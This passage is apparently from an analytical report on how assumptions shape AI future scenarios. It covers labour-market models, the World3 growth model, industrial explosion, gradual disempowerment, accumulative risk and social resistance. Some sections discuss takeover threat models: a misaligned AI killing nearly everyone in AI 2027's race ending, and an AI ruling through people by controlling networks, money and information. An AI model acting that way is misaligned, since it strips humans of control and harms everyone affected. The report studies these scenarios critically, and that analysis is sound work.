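The second assumption is how fast cognitive wages adjust. If they adjust immediately, they fall to 42% below what they would be without AI, and only 2.6% of cognitive workers are unemployed. If they hardly adjust, they end up 2.8% higher than they would be without AI, and 24% of cognitive workers are unemployed. A scenario author who reports only unemployment could therefore use the same inputs about AI to present either a calm job market or a disaster.

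Workers' losses can be easier to compensate when AI is more capable. In the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore cognitive workers' income and still leave everyone else more than 20% ahead. Another case assumes that AI is only as capable and widely used as in the substantial scenario, but automates as much work and leaves laid-off workers searching as long as in the extreme one. It also assumes that AI creates no new tasks and that capital is scarce. GDP then rises by only 7.2%, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the gain, which would give the people asked to pay more reason to refuse.

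### The loop that the model leaves out

The extreme scenario's job market, with 11.9% unemployment and a labour share of 45%, is slightly worse than Citrini's. It doesn't lead to a slump because the model has no mechanism that could start one. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the effects of weak demand, so job losses can't reduce spending and cause more job losses. They also leave out financial crises. No inputs can produce Citrini's spiral, so the model's good growth figures are not evidence against it.

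The memo has the opposite gap, with many ways for a loss to spread but hardly any for cheaper production to help workers. In both works, laid-off professionals crowd into other occupations. In the model, wages in those occupations rise by a third because a richer economy needs more of the work that AI can't do. In the memo, they fall because more people compete for the jobs while customers spend less.

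The wage rise in the model also depends on the paper's assumption that robotics won't progress rapidly before 2030. In the memo, by contrast, self-driving vehicles start to take the driving jobs that the first laid-off workers had found. The model also omits a hopeful feedback, in which AI research makes AI itself more capable, so growth can't take off as some researchers expect.

A rough calculation from the paper's figures suggests that if the model included demand, the extreme scenario might have too much of it rather than too little. The capital stock starts at 3.5 times annual GDP and ends up 56% larger than without AI, so the extra capital is worth almost two years of GDP. To build it between mid-2026 and 2030, companies would have to invest more than half of GDP every year on top of normal investment. That would far exceed the spending lost by workers, but the difficulty would be finding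 the savings, builders and equipment. The paper sets the supply of capital higher than saving at historical rates would allow, on the grounds that investors around the world can pay for computing power and companies can build it within a year or two.

If companies invested on that scale, a surge in prices would be more likely than a collapse in demand. The gap Citrini describes would appear if companies automated just as much work but invested little. Anyone writing a scenario of mass layoffs therefore has to specify how much companies invest, as well as how many people they lay off.

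### Prosperity with hardly any jobs

AI 2040, the scenario of a negotiated slowdown, reportedly describes a prosperous United States in which only 8% of Americans do paid work. In Citrini's crisis, unemployment is 10.2% and most adults still have jobs. About 56% of adults would be employed if 62% work or look for work, which is roughly the American rate in recent years. Citrini's 10.2% isn't directly comparable with AI 2040's 8%, because unemployment counts only people who are looking for a job. A country where almost nobody works or wants to work could have an unemployment rate near zero.

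These endings differ in how people without wages get an income. Suppose an economy of ten households has an output of 100, of which 60 goes to wages, an average of 6 per household. AI then triples output to 300, wages fall to 15, and one household owns everything that earns the other 285. Without redistribution, wages provide an average of only 1.5 per household, and most families are ruined even though the economy is three times as rich. A 16% tax on profits, divided equally, would bring the average back to 6. If output had stayed at 100 and wages had fallen to the same 5% of it, the tax would have to be 58%. Growth lowers the tax rate needed to replace lost wages, but it doesn't ensure that a government will impose the tax. Korinek and colleagues note that transfers on the scale their extreme scenario needs have no precedent as a response to new technology. In past cases, such as the American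 regions that lost jobs to Chinese imports, compensation mostly did not follow automatically.

In the memo, Congress has two bills that could close the gap. The "Transition Economy Act" would pay displaced workers with money from borrowing and a tax on AI computing. The "Shared AI Prosperity Act" would give the public a claim on AI's profits and pay households a dividend. Neither has passed by June 2028. If either had become law with enough funding in early 2027, the same layoffs could have led to a much milder ending. The stalled bills matter as much to the crisis as the AI's capability, yet the memo gives them only a few paragraphs.

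The two bills would also distribute power differently. A government can cut a payment in its next budget, while a household that owns shares has a legal claim that is harder to take away. People who live on transfers also can't strike as workers can, because they have no work to withhold. If a small group controlled both the AI and the payments, a country where 8% of people work could be both prosperous and under concentrated human control.

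## Assuming how far physical resources reach

Enough machines must exist to do the work in a scenario where most people live well without working, or to keep the electricity running in one where AI rules without human help. Both scenarios therefore depend on how fast industry is assumed to expand before it runs short of materials, energy or time.

The best-documented case of a resource assumption deciding how a scenario ends is *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a book about a computer model called World3. Dennis Meadows assembled the team that built the model for the Club of Rome, a loose network of people looking for new approaches to social and environmental problems. The book sold 10 million copies, and critics found its weak point within a year.

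### How World3 produces a collapse

World3 covers the years 1900 to 2100 and has five sectors: population, agriculture, industry, resources and pollution. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012), whose columnist rewrote the model line by line, likens its diagram to an oil refinery, with tanks, pipes and valves. Each tank holds a stock, such as people, farmland or factories, and the computer updates it in small steps of time:

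$$\text{new level} = \text{old level} + \Delta t\,(\text{inflow} - \text{outflow}).$$

Births add to the population and deaths reduce it. The rates of change in the model depend on its other quantities, which creates feedbacks. Factories make goods, some of which become new factories, so industrial growth reinforces itself. The stock of resources can only shrink, because it consists of ores and fuels that don't renew themselves.

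The "standard run" assumes no major change in how society had worked since 1900. It starts with enough resources to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. As mines run down, industry has to use more of its equipment to obtain resources, which leaves less for making anything else.

An invented example shows why growth then turns into decline. Suppose equipment worth 100 can produce output worth 40 a year, companies invest a fifth of that output, and equipment worth 5 wears out each year. Investment is 8, so the stock of equipment grows by 3. If obtaining resources ties up half the equipment, output falls to 20 and investment to 4, which is less than the 5 that wears out, so the stock shrinks. In World3, farming and health services shrink along with industry because they need its fertiliser, machinery and laboratories. The population keeps rising for a while, since family size changes slowly,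 and then the death rate climbs.

The Meadows team expected readers to ask whether there might be more resources than the model assumed, so they doubled the amount. The simulated society still collapsed, because of pollution. The team then added one improvement after another to the model, starting in the simulated year 1975.

| Assumptions | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Standard run | Resources run down |
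| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, with recycling that cuts the need for new material to a quarter | Pollution |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Shortage of farmland and food |
| The same, with harvests per hectare doubled | Pollution again, because industry has grown so much |
| Perfect voluntary birth control instead of bigger harvests | Shortage of food, a decade or two later |
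| All of these together | Eroded land, depleted resources and pollution at once |

The team concluded that the structure of the feedbacks mattered far more than the exact numbers. That conclusion is reasonable for these runs, but every improvement in the table happens only once, by a factor of two or four.

### Technology that keeps improving

A one-off improvement buys little time against exponential growth. Let $R$ be the supply in years at today's rate of use, $g$ the yearly growth of output, and $r$ the yearly fall in the resources needed per unit of output. With continuous growth, the supply lasts

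$$T = \frac{\ln\!\big(1 + (g-r)R\big)}{g-r}$$

years. When $g = r$, use stays constant and the supply lasts $R$ years. The table takes World3's 250 years and an illustrative growth rate of 4%.

| Assumption | Supply lasts |
|---|---|
| No improvement | 60 years |
| Twice the resources | 76 years |
| Need per unit of output falls once, to a quarter | 93 years |
| Need falls by 2% every year | 90 years |
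| Need falls by 4% every year | 250 years |
| Need falls by 5% every year | For ever |

In the last row, all future use adds up to only 100 years' worth at today's rate, so 150 years' worth stays in the ground. Two people can agree about the size of the reserves and still expect opposite endings if one assumes one-off improvements and the other assumes continuous ones.

Robert Boyd showed this in 1972 using World2, MIT engineer Jay Forrester's simpler forerunner of World3. Boyd added technology as a variable that could grow during the run and affect the others, and the collapse disappeared. Forrester had tested technology too, but as a fixed change. In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems (Part II)*, published in Reason, he halves the pollution from a given amount of industry, which delays the collapse by 20 years and lets the population grow 25% larger first.

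Boyd's result is no better evidence for abundance than Forrester's is for collapse, because Boyd added growing technology to the model as an assumption. His result does show that the model can't settle the dispute between people who expect technology to keep up and people who don't, because each side can produce the ending it expects by entering its own assumption.

*Models of Doom* (1973), by a group at the University of Sussex, similarly argued that gradual improvement in finding resources, controlling pollution and growing food would postpone the collapse in World3 indefinitely, provided that it kept pace with population and consumption. Other critics criticised World3 for treating coal, iron and diamonds as one generic resource, which means that a shortage of one material can never lead industry to switch to another. The model also contains more than 400 constants and starting values,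 and its developers published no statistical analysis of the errors in them.

### The reply, and the record since

Lane (2019) records in *New Truths Begin as Heresies* that the Meadows team replied in a chapter of the Sussex volume. Their best argument against endless improvement was already in *The Limits to Growth*. At a sugar-beet plant, removing the first 30% of the organic waste from the water cost less than a dollar a pound, but at 95% each further pound cost $60. If every improvement costs more than the last, $r$ falls over time and growth eventually overtakes it. This is a serious argument, but the figures come from one method of cleaning water, and a cheaper method would bring the cost of each further pound back down.

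Lane also insists that the model was never meant to forecast. American Scientist finds that hard to accept, given the book's blunt statements about the future. But the statement it quotes is conditional, since it begins "If the present growth trends continue unchanged". Readers of the 1935 population projection also forgot that it was conditional. Forrester had less excuse when he advised a congressional committee to curtail investment in industry and food production to slow population growth. A conditional result can't justify such a painful policy unless somebody also shows that the conditions hold.

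Graham Turner later compared the model's output with data for 1970 to 2000 and reported a close match. The match supports World3 as a description of growth but provides little evidence about the collapse, because the standard run exhausts its resources only around the middle of this century. A model with the right growth rates and no limits could also have matched the data up to 2000. The same problem came up with METR's time horizons, where the exponential and faster curves stay close together for the first year or more.

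World3 also assumes that people's attitudes and choices will follow the patterns of the growth years even as food and income fall. The team concedes in the book that these would surely change, and that the model is valid only up to the point where growth ends and the collapse begins.

### The argument for an industrial explosion

In World3, demand grows exponentially while technology improves only in a few single steps. Many AI scenarios instead assume that technology grows exponentially and the physical world keeps up. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a large population of superhuman AI agents to develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology a year or two after they start inventing. Epoch AI argues that people who debate such claims should think harder about what it takes to build things. For example,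 an AI system could finish designing a spacecraft before anyone has mined the metal for it.

The case for fast building is known as the industrial explosion. Today a company that wants to double its output needs more workers as well as more machines, and the world's workforce grows slowly. If AI could do the planning and engineering, and robots could do the digging, wiring and assembly, a shortage of workers would no longer limit growth. Output would grow as fast as machines could build more machines, including more robots.

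The pace of expansion depends on how much new equipment a given stock can produce in a year, after replacing what wears out. A thousandfold expansion takes about ten doublings, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

| Net new equipment per year, as a share of the existing stock | Doubling time | Thousandfold expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 year | 10 years |
| 41% | 2 years | 20 years |
| 15% | 5 years | 50 years |
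| 7% | 10 years | 100 years |

A scenario author who writes that "robots then build more robots" is assuming one row of this table, usually without saying which. The first row requires the world's mines, power stations and factories together to reproduce their full value each year. Nothing in physics forbids this, and bacteria copy themselves in well under an hour. But bacteria need only simple nutrients and warm water, while a robot needs motors, bearings, magnets and chips, many of which come from factories that took years to build.

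### Chips and electricity in 2026

Measured by sales, AI hardware is already growing at about the pace in the table's first row. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026) reports that sales at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rose 106% in a year. Data centres accounted for $89 billion of the quarter's sales, or $356 billion at a yearly rate.

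Four more doublings would bring that to $5.7 trillion a year, close to 5% of everything the world produces. Ten would bring it to $364 trillion, about three times what the world produces. Growth of this kind can come from diverting money, engineers and electricity from other uses for perhaps four or five doublings. After that, the economy as a whole has to grow quickly too, and Nvidia's sales are no evidence that it can. (Computing power can rise faster than spending if chips get cheaper, but the chips still have to be made and plugged in.)

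The figures for electricity are similar. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the largest site in operation, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. One such site is a big building project for the world's richest companies, but a thousand would need about 946 gigawatts of new supply, roughly twice what the United States uses on average.

### Supply chains, construction and the replies

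Critics of fast scenarios draw on experience with power plants, data centres, chip factories and mines. They argue that a sudden acceleration is a different kind of task from steadily building 5% more a year, because each project depends on materials and skilled labour from many other projects. Some add that nobody who builds such things for a living believes in a thousandfold expansion. The builders' doubt deserves some weight, but their experience comes entirely from an industry that depends on human labour, and the argument for explosive growth assumes that industry no longer does.

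Defenders of fast-growth scenarios accept that bottlenecks exist but deny that they slow growth enough to matter. They also argue that the assumptions are linked. If AI companies are close to automating their own research, they are probably also close to robots that can build and run power stations, chip factories and mines. If AI takes over a large part of office work, its owners will have the revenue to pay for all this. That revenue matters because, on one projection, capital spending by the largest cloud companies was due to exceed their cash flow by the third quarter of 2026, after which further growth depends on lenders, investors or much higher sales.

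Better AI can design a robot and write the software that controls it, but existing factories have to make the first million. At first, the number of robots can therefore double only as fast as today's supply chains allow, even if later doublings are faster.

A single slow-growing input can also hold back the rest of production. Suppose robot assembly capacity doubles every year while the supply of magnets doubles every five. After ten years there is capacity to assemble about a thousand times as many robots, but only enough magnets for four times as many. Now suppose engineers, helped by AI, also halve the magnets needed per robot every two years. Five halvings in the decade make the same magnets go 32 times as far, which allows 128 times the original number of robots. This is another case of Boyd's growing technology. Any claim about whether magnets, turbines or copper will stop an industrial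 explosion therefore depends on an assumption about substitution.

Construction time limits growth less directly than people on either side tend to suppose, because growth also depends on how much can be built in parallel. If an industrial complex takes three years to build and can equip one copy of itself in that time, capacity doubles every three years, and a thousandfold expansion takes 30 years. If each complex can equip seven copies at once, one becomes eight in three years, so capacity doubles every year. A chip factory does take years to build, but estimating how fast chip production could grow also requires knowing how many new factories the existing ones can equip at once.

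None of this gives scenario authors a doubling time they can copy. Doubling industry in one year would require success at every link in the chain, including those where engineers have to find substitutes. Even doubling in five years would be extraordinary, since industry would have to grow by 15% a year for as long as the expansion lasts. An author who can't defend one figure should write the scenario with both and check whether the ending changes.

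### Which endings depend on it?

Suppose a society has 100,000 capable robots when AI becomes able to do most mental work, and needs 100 million to do its physical work. It will have enough in ten years if the number of robots doubles every year, but if the number doubles every five years, it will take 50 years, and most people who were adults at the start will have retired by then.

Scenarios of human extinction depend most on this assumption. In the race ending of AI 2027, AI kills nearly everyone by the end of 2030. If people were still repairing the power lines and running the chip factories then, killing them would cut off the AI's own supply of electricity and chips. With slow doublings, a misaligned system would need human workers for decades, which would give them time to notice and resist. People could still lose control to AI, because a system that controlled networks, money and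 information could rule through people, as human rulers do, instead of replacing them.

Scarce hardware can make concentrated human control more likely. If chips and electricity supply are hard to add, whoever already owns them keeps an advantage, because rivals can't buy enough to catch up. If the hardware supply grows fast, capable machines might spread more widely, or the first owner might extend its lead, depending on who gets to buy the new machines.

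The worst combination for work and income may be fast progress in software and slow progress in robotics. Office workers lose their pay within a few years, while homes, food and energy get no cheaper because robots are still rare. People who do physical work gain in this case, as they do in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. If robotics also advances quickly, physical workers lose that protection, but there is far more to share out. A hopeful author therefore can't assume that plumbers stay in work because robots are rare and also that robots make everyone rich in the same decade.

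### Is AI forecasting World3 over again?

Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on the history of forecasting, thinks that AI forecasters are repeating the mistakes of the 1970s. In *The Doom Franchise* (2026), he sees an old kind of apocalyptic movement with a new tool, the computer, whose charts and simulations make a prophecy look objective. Exponential growth makes it alarming. He also worries that such forecasts turn political choices into technical ones, so that only certain experts get a say. Forrester's advice to Congress is a fair example of this.

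The comparison holds where the assumed shape of a curve decides the result. World3 collapses because it assumes that technology improves in single steps, and the AI 2027 timelines model gave an early date largely because it assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the last. The data couldn't settle either assumption, and a reader who saw only the chart would have missed it.

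But the two kinds of forecast would go wrong in opposite directions. Disaster comes in World3 because growth runs into physical limits, and in AI 2027 because it doesn't run into them soon enough. If the Meadows team underestimated technology, that is hardly a reason to think AI forecasters overestimate it. Recht's comparison also covers climate models, which use exponentials and computers too. American Scientist distinguishes more carefully between the models, noting that climate models rest on decades of measurements and well-understood physics, while World3 had neither for its social and economic parts. AI forecasts are closer to World3 in this respect, although AI Futures has at least published ranges for its inputs and tested what happens when the curve changes.

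Recht's second charge fits badly with his first. He calls scenarios like AI 2027 "design documents, not forecasts", because they draw on what engineers and executives say they want to build, and companies then receive trillions of dollars to build it. If he is right, the scenarios are more likely to come true than an ordinary prophecy, since rich organisations are working to fulfil them. But his description is only partly true. AI 2040, a later scenario from the same team, describes governments holding AI below superintelligence for years, and no AI company has that as its business plan.

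His remark that exponential progress requires exponential resources is more useful than either charge, because anyone can check it. A thousandfold expansion needs turbines as well as a design document, and turbine makers' order books are a better guide to the next few doublings than the history of failed prophecies. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), which is just as sceptical of technological doom in general, accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning and must be evaluated separately. Its closest example from the nineteenth century is the "coal question", the fear that industrial civilisation would end when the coal ran out. Coal was then the only source of industrial power in use, so the reasoning was sound, but the list of fuels it relied on later turned out to be too short.

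## Assuming how people and institutions respond

People change their behaviour when they expect trouble. They strike, vote, sue, move their savings or back a politician who promises to stop it. Many AI scenarios end as they do because people do none of these things, or because everybody reacts in the same way. In AI 2027, people are happy to lose their jobs. In the Citrini memo, Congress stays deadlocked while unemployment passes 10%.

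The assumption matters most in scenarios of slow change, because people have years to react. Two papers describe such scenarios in detail. In one, institutions keep running but stop serving people, a form of loss of control to AI. In the other, institutions collapse, which is social breakdown. The Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks neither scenario is likely to happen as described, because both leave out organised opposition.

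### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence without any AI system seizing power and without a sudden jump in capability. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because none of the three can run without human work and thought.
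3. As AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where the present system already rewards things that harm people, AI pursues those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one area spreads to the others, for instance when companies use their profits to influence laws.
6. In the end people can't command resources or affect outcomes, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

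Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people earn that money by working. If AI does the work, people lose that income and companies have less reason to make what they want. Companies that insist on human decisions lose business to faster rivals that use AI. Students who expect AI to take over an occupation stop training for it, so employers find fewer qualified people and have another reason to use AI.

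On culture, Kulveit and colleagues point out that an ideology needs living followers. An ideology that ruins every community that adopts it eventually runs out of followers, which has limited the damage ideologies can do. That limit disappears if AI systems can produce ideas and pass them to one another. Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. People wrote about Sydney so much that it entered the training data of later models, and users can now get other companies' models to imitate it by entering a few lines of text. The example shows that a pattern of behavior can spread through training data, but human journalists and users did most of the work of spreading this one.

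The argument about the state is stronger. Besides obedient soldiers and officials, a government needs taxpayers. In "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income instead of taxes, citizens tend to have less say. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used AI for policing would need its citizens even less. Norway has remained a democracy despite its great oil wealth, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, and most Norwegians still work and pay tax.

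If the state responded to lost jobs by taxing AI and paying everybody an income, Kulveit and colleagues argue, people would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) omits this problem from its flowchart of gradual disempowerment, which runs from widespread AI use to lost jobs to people who can't afford basic needs. A basic income would prevent the last step, but people could still lose their influence.

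People might even lose influence while getting richer. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and contrast it with an absolute kind, in which AI outbids people for land and energy. The six steps make a better case that people would gradually lose influence than that the loss would be permanent. As Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, handing decisions to AI doesn't by itself amount to permanent disempowerment. People must also have lost every realistic way of taking the decisions back, which has to be argued separately.

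### Small harms that add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligence causes disaster at a stroke, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative kind, smaller harms weaken society until a shock that it would once have survived destroys it. Her illustration, set in 2040, goes roughly like this:

1. Fake material and personalised propaganda leave people unable to agree on basic facts.
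2. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared.
3. Governments watch their citizens more closely, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance.
4. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and mutual distrust hampers the repair work.
5. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

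A basic income might have prevented some of the damage, but the scenario assumes that political constraints and corporate resistance to taxes keep it from working.

Whether harms accumulate depends on how quickly society repairs them. Suppose new harms do 6 points of damage a year, society collapses at 50 points, and each year institutions first repair a fixed share of the damage they inherited. Then, with $r$ as that share,

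$$\text{damage next year} = (1-r) \times \text{damage this year} + 6.$$

| Share of damage repaired each year | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Collapse in year 9 |
| 10% | Collapse in year 18 |
| 20% | No collapse; damage levels off at 30 points |
| 20%, falling to 10% once damage passes 20 points | Collapse in year 19 |

The harms from AI are the same in every row. Kasirzadeh assumes something like the last row, since she holds that accumulated damage reduces society's capacity to correct itself. She allows for temporary recoveries, but she has no measurements of how fast that capacity would fall and calls for simulations to find out.

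She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the Covid-19 pandemic, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Although the pandemic is good evidence that damage spreads fast, it is weak evidence that the damage is irreversible, because most of those economies were growing again within two years.

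### Where is the opposition?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) accuses both papers of *technological determinism*. Its strong form is the view that technology develops by its own logic and determines how society changes. In the weaker form, society also influences technology, but technology has the greater influence. He objects that both papers contain only reinforcing feedback.

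The charge is somewhat overstated, because both accounts include resistance. Citizens in Kasirzadeh's account resist surveillance, but this only brings more of it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, protests and revolution, but in their account AI weakens all of them. Both accounts have a structural assumption that resistance always fails, and readers can reasonably ask what would happen without that assumption.

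Jedlička proposes several social mechanisms that could send a scenario in another direction:

- Interpretation: people act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. A sound bank can fail because its customers think it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, workers may turn against AI after layoffs that bad management caused.
- Mobilisation and countermobilisation: people who lose work or independence organise against AI, while those whose living depends on it organise to defend it.
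- Lock-in: early choices become hard to reverse. The Gauge Act of 1846 settled a fight over the width of Britain's railway tracks, and decisions about publishing AI models could last as long.
- Differences between countries: the EU's social protection may help it absorb job losses, while China's government can control both the use of AI and public debate about it.
- Attachment and reactance: some people bond with AI companions and will defend them. Others feel that AI restricts their freedom and fight to get it back.

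Some of these mechanisms support the gradual scenarios, because attachment, lock-in and a large group of people who depend on AI for their income would all make disempowerment harder to reverse. Adding all the mechanisms to a scenario widens the range of endings without showing which is most likely. Jedlička acknowledges that he doesn't turn his mechanisms into a systematic procedure for building scenarios. An author could add public opposition as a factor in a cross-impact table, but would still have to decide how strongly job losses increase it and how strongly it slows AI.

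His most original idea is the "social singularity". The technological singularity is a supposed threshold after which AI development leaps ahead. A social singularity is a rupture that people cause because they expect AI to reach that threshold. It could happen long before AI does, or even if AI never does. The reaction has to go beyond ordinary protest and redirect how companies develop AI or how governments control it, which the pauses and public campaigns of 2026 have not done so far.

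Such a rupture could stop advanced AI from being built, but it could also end badly. If the authorities crush a revolt, they may come out stronger, which would make concentrated human control more likely. If nobody wins, the conflict could cause social breakdown. The printing press helped to spread the Reformation, and Jedlička thinks it plausibly played a part in the wars that followed, including the Thirty Years' War. Hopeful authors leave out conflict at least as often as grim ones do. For example, a scenario in which AI makes everyone rich by 2035 usually doesn't include people who are angry in 2030 because they have lost out.

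### Do people keep any leverage?

Kulveit and colleagues wrote before Jedlička, but their argument is a good reply to his. Strikes, taxes and votes have worked in societies that needed their people. A strike hurts an employer because production stops, and a refusal to pay tax hurts a government because it runs short of money. AI could remove both problems. Governments' need for obedient soldiers and officials also helps to protect elections, and AI could remove that need too. Hollywood writers won rules on the use of AI by striking in 2023, but the studios still needed them to write.

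Timing is therefore crucial. Suppose a general strike can force a government to act as long as people still do at least 30% of the country's essential work, and that organising one takes three years. If AI takes over 10% of the work each year, a strike can succeed for the first seven years, so organisers could start as late as year 4. If it takes over 20% a year, a strike can succeed for only three and a half years, and organisers would have to start within the first six months.

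| People start organising when AI does | AI takes over 10% a year | AI takes over 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the work | Ready in year 8, a year late | Ready after 5½ years, two years late |
| 20% of the work | Ready in year 5, in time | Ready after 4 years, six months late |

This makes Jedlička's point about expectations more important than he makes it. People who wait until half the work is gone lose in both columns. Acting on what they expect gives them a chance, at least if AI advances slowly, but they may see little reason to hurry. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and collapse only later, though still before AI can do everything. If so, workers would have the most leverage while their wages were still rising.

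The 30% limit is invented, and workers' real leverage also depends on *which* work is left. If robots are slow to arrive, a few thousand people who repair power lines could shut down a country in which AI does 95% of the work. An author who assumes workers have lost their power should therefore check which jobs people still do in the scenario.

It is also unclear how much political influence depends on economic usefulness. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are careful not to upset them. This is partly because pensioners vote, and partly because younger voters have parents and expect to grow old themselves. A population in which nobody worked would still have votes, but no majority of workers to support it. It might keep its influence if it had used those votes early enough to secure ownership of AI companies or independent control of the police. Kulveit and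 colleagues agree that people can still intervene. But they warn that a country that gives up some of AI's benefits to keep people in charge may fall behind countries that don't, so one electorate's decision may not be enough.

### What the machine-breakers achieved

Early nineteenth-century Britain provides a test of assumptions about both people and institutions. In 1811 and 1812 the Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines that they blamed for ruining their trades. The government sent soldiers against them, and in 1812 Parliament made breaking textile machinery punishable by death. Farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s.

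The two revolts are evidence against any scenario in which millions of people quietly accept losing their livelihoods. They are weaker evidence that opposition changes the outcome. Jedlička notes that their direct impact was often short-lived, and mechanisation continued.

Over the following century, British workers won legal unions, the vote and higher pay, so in the long run society adapted. But they won these things while factories needed workers and the army needed recruits, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need. The case refutes the idea that people stay passive, but it doesn't refute their main argument. Earlier technologies can't settle that argument, because none could replace people in nearly every kind of work.

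The case is more of a problem for Kasirzadeh's story. Resistance and repression fed each other for a while, as they do there, but the spiral stopped, and later governments made concessions. However, no attack in 1812 could have cut off electricity on three continents, and one country's history can't show that such spirals always stop.

### When a scenario changes what it describes

People also react to the scenarios themselves. A forecast or scenario is *reflexive* if publishing it changes the chance that it comes true. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about how fast computer chips were improving. The industry then used it as a baseline for planning, and companies worked to keep up with it because they expected their competitors to. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

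Recht's description of AI scenarios as design documents implies that they can work in the same way. A pessimistic forecast, by contrast, can discourage investment. Stories of disaster can have opposing effects. A scenario of mass layoffs might persuade a legislature to prepare unemployment benefits and also frighten investors into selling, as the Citrini memo may have done. Jedlička adds that the idea of a technological singularity could be self-defeating if it provokes people to prevent one.

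This makes it hard to judge a scenario by what happens afterwards. Suppose an author gives a crisis a 40% chance, a critic gives it 5%, and a reader thinks each is equally likely to be right. No crisis comes. If nobody acted on the warning, the reader should now give the author's view a probability of

$$\frac{0.60}{0.60 + 0.95} \approx 39\%.$$

But suppose the warning led to a new law, which would have cut the risk from 40% to 10% if the author was right and left it at 5% if the critic was. The figure is then

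$$\frac{0.90}{0.90 + 0.95} \approx 49\%,$$

and the reader has learned almost nothing from the lack of a crisis.

Any author who predicts a disaster that doesn't happen can claim that the warning worked. That claim is credible only if the author wrote down beforehand what would prevent the disaster, so that critics can check whether anyone did it and whether it was enough. Predictions that come true need a similar check. The customers who expected their bank to fail were right about the failure but wrong about the bank's finances.

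Agreement between forecasters can mislead because, as Sarma and colleagues warn, forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives and so can make the same mistakes. If five groups predict advanced AI by 2030 after reading one another's work, and investors then spend as though the date were settled, neither the agreement nor the spending is independent evidence that the first group was right.

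## Testing which assumption produces the ending, and how likely it is

However many forecasters agree on a scenario, its ending may depend on a single assumption that they all share. An author or a critic can look for that assumption by changing parts of the scenario and working out the ending again:

1. List the assumptions, including whatever the author holds fixed or leaves out.
2. Change one at a time, across the whole range that seems plausible, and note where the ending changes.
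3. Change them in pairs.
4. Change the causal structure, by adding or removing a feedback.
5. Compare all the versions and find the conditions that separate the good endings from the bad ones.

The range in step 2 matters because changing every input by the same 10% treats a careful measurement and a wild guess alike. In the earlier unemployment benefit example, changing the employers' 18-month delay in adopting AI by 10% would not affect whether the benefit arrived in time, but a delay of zero or three years could.

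### How single changes can mislead

Suppose a scenario has three yes-or-no assumptions: whether people keep control of AI, whether job loss is high, and whether the government redistributes income. In this scenario, society breaks down if people lose control of AI, or if job loss is high and the government doesn't redistribute income.

| Starting point | Ending | Single changes that reverse it |
|---|---|---|
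| Hopeful: control holds, job loss is low, government redistributes | No breakdown | Control fails |
| Jobs crisis: control holds, job loss is high, no redistribution | Breakdown | Lower job loss, or redistribution |
| Everything goes wrong: control fails, job loss is high, no redistribution | Breakdown | None |

Changing one assumption at a time leads to different conclusions about the same rule depending on the starting scenario, even when the tester makes no mistakes. Someone who starts with the hopeful version will conclude that only control matters. Starting with the jobs crisis, they will conclude that control makes no difference, because society breaks down with or without it. If everything goes wrong in the starting scenario, no single change helps, so the breakdown looks inevitable.

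Changing two assumptions together corrects the impressions left by changing one at a time. The hopeful scenario no longer ends well if job loss is high and income isn't redistributed. Keeping control while redistributing income prevents the bad ending in the scenario where everything goes wrong. Testing pairs takes more work but is feasible. Ten yes-or-no assumptions need 10 single changes and 45 pairs, compared with 1,024 combinations in all.

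Changing the inputs can't reveal a cause that the author left out, so step 4 is separate. World3's collapse went away only when critics let technology keep improving, and the Anthropic Institute's model can't produce a slump because it has no link from lost jobs to lost sales. For influential AI forecasts, Sarma and colleagues want this kind of testing to come from institutions independent of the organisations whose futures the forecasts predict.

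### Letting the failures define the scenarios

Anyone can do step 5 for three assumptions by reading a list of eight combinations, but dozens of assumptions require a computer. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed a method for this called *robust decision making*. Analysts start with a plan instead of a prediction, run a model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions, and record where the plan succeeds and fails. They then look for a plan that does well across a wide range of futures, even if another plan would do better in the future they consider most likely.

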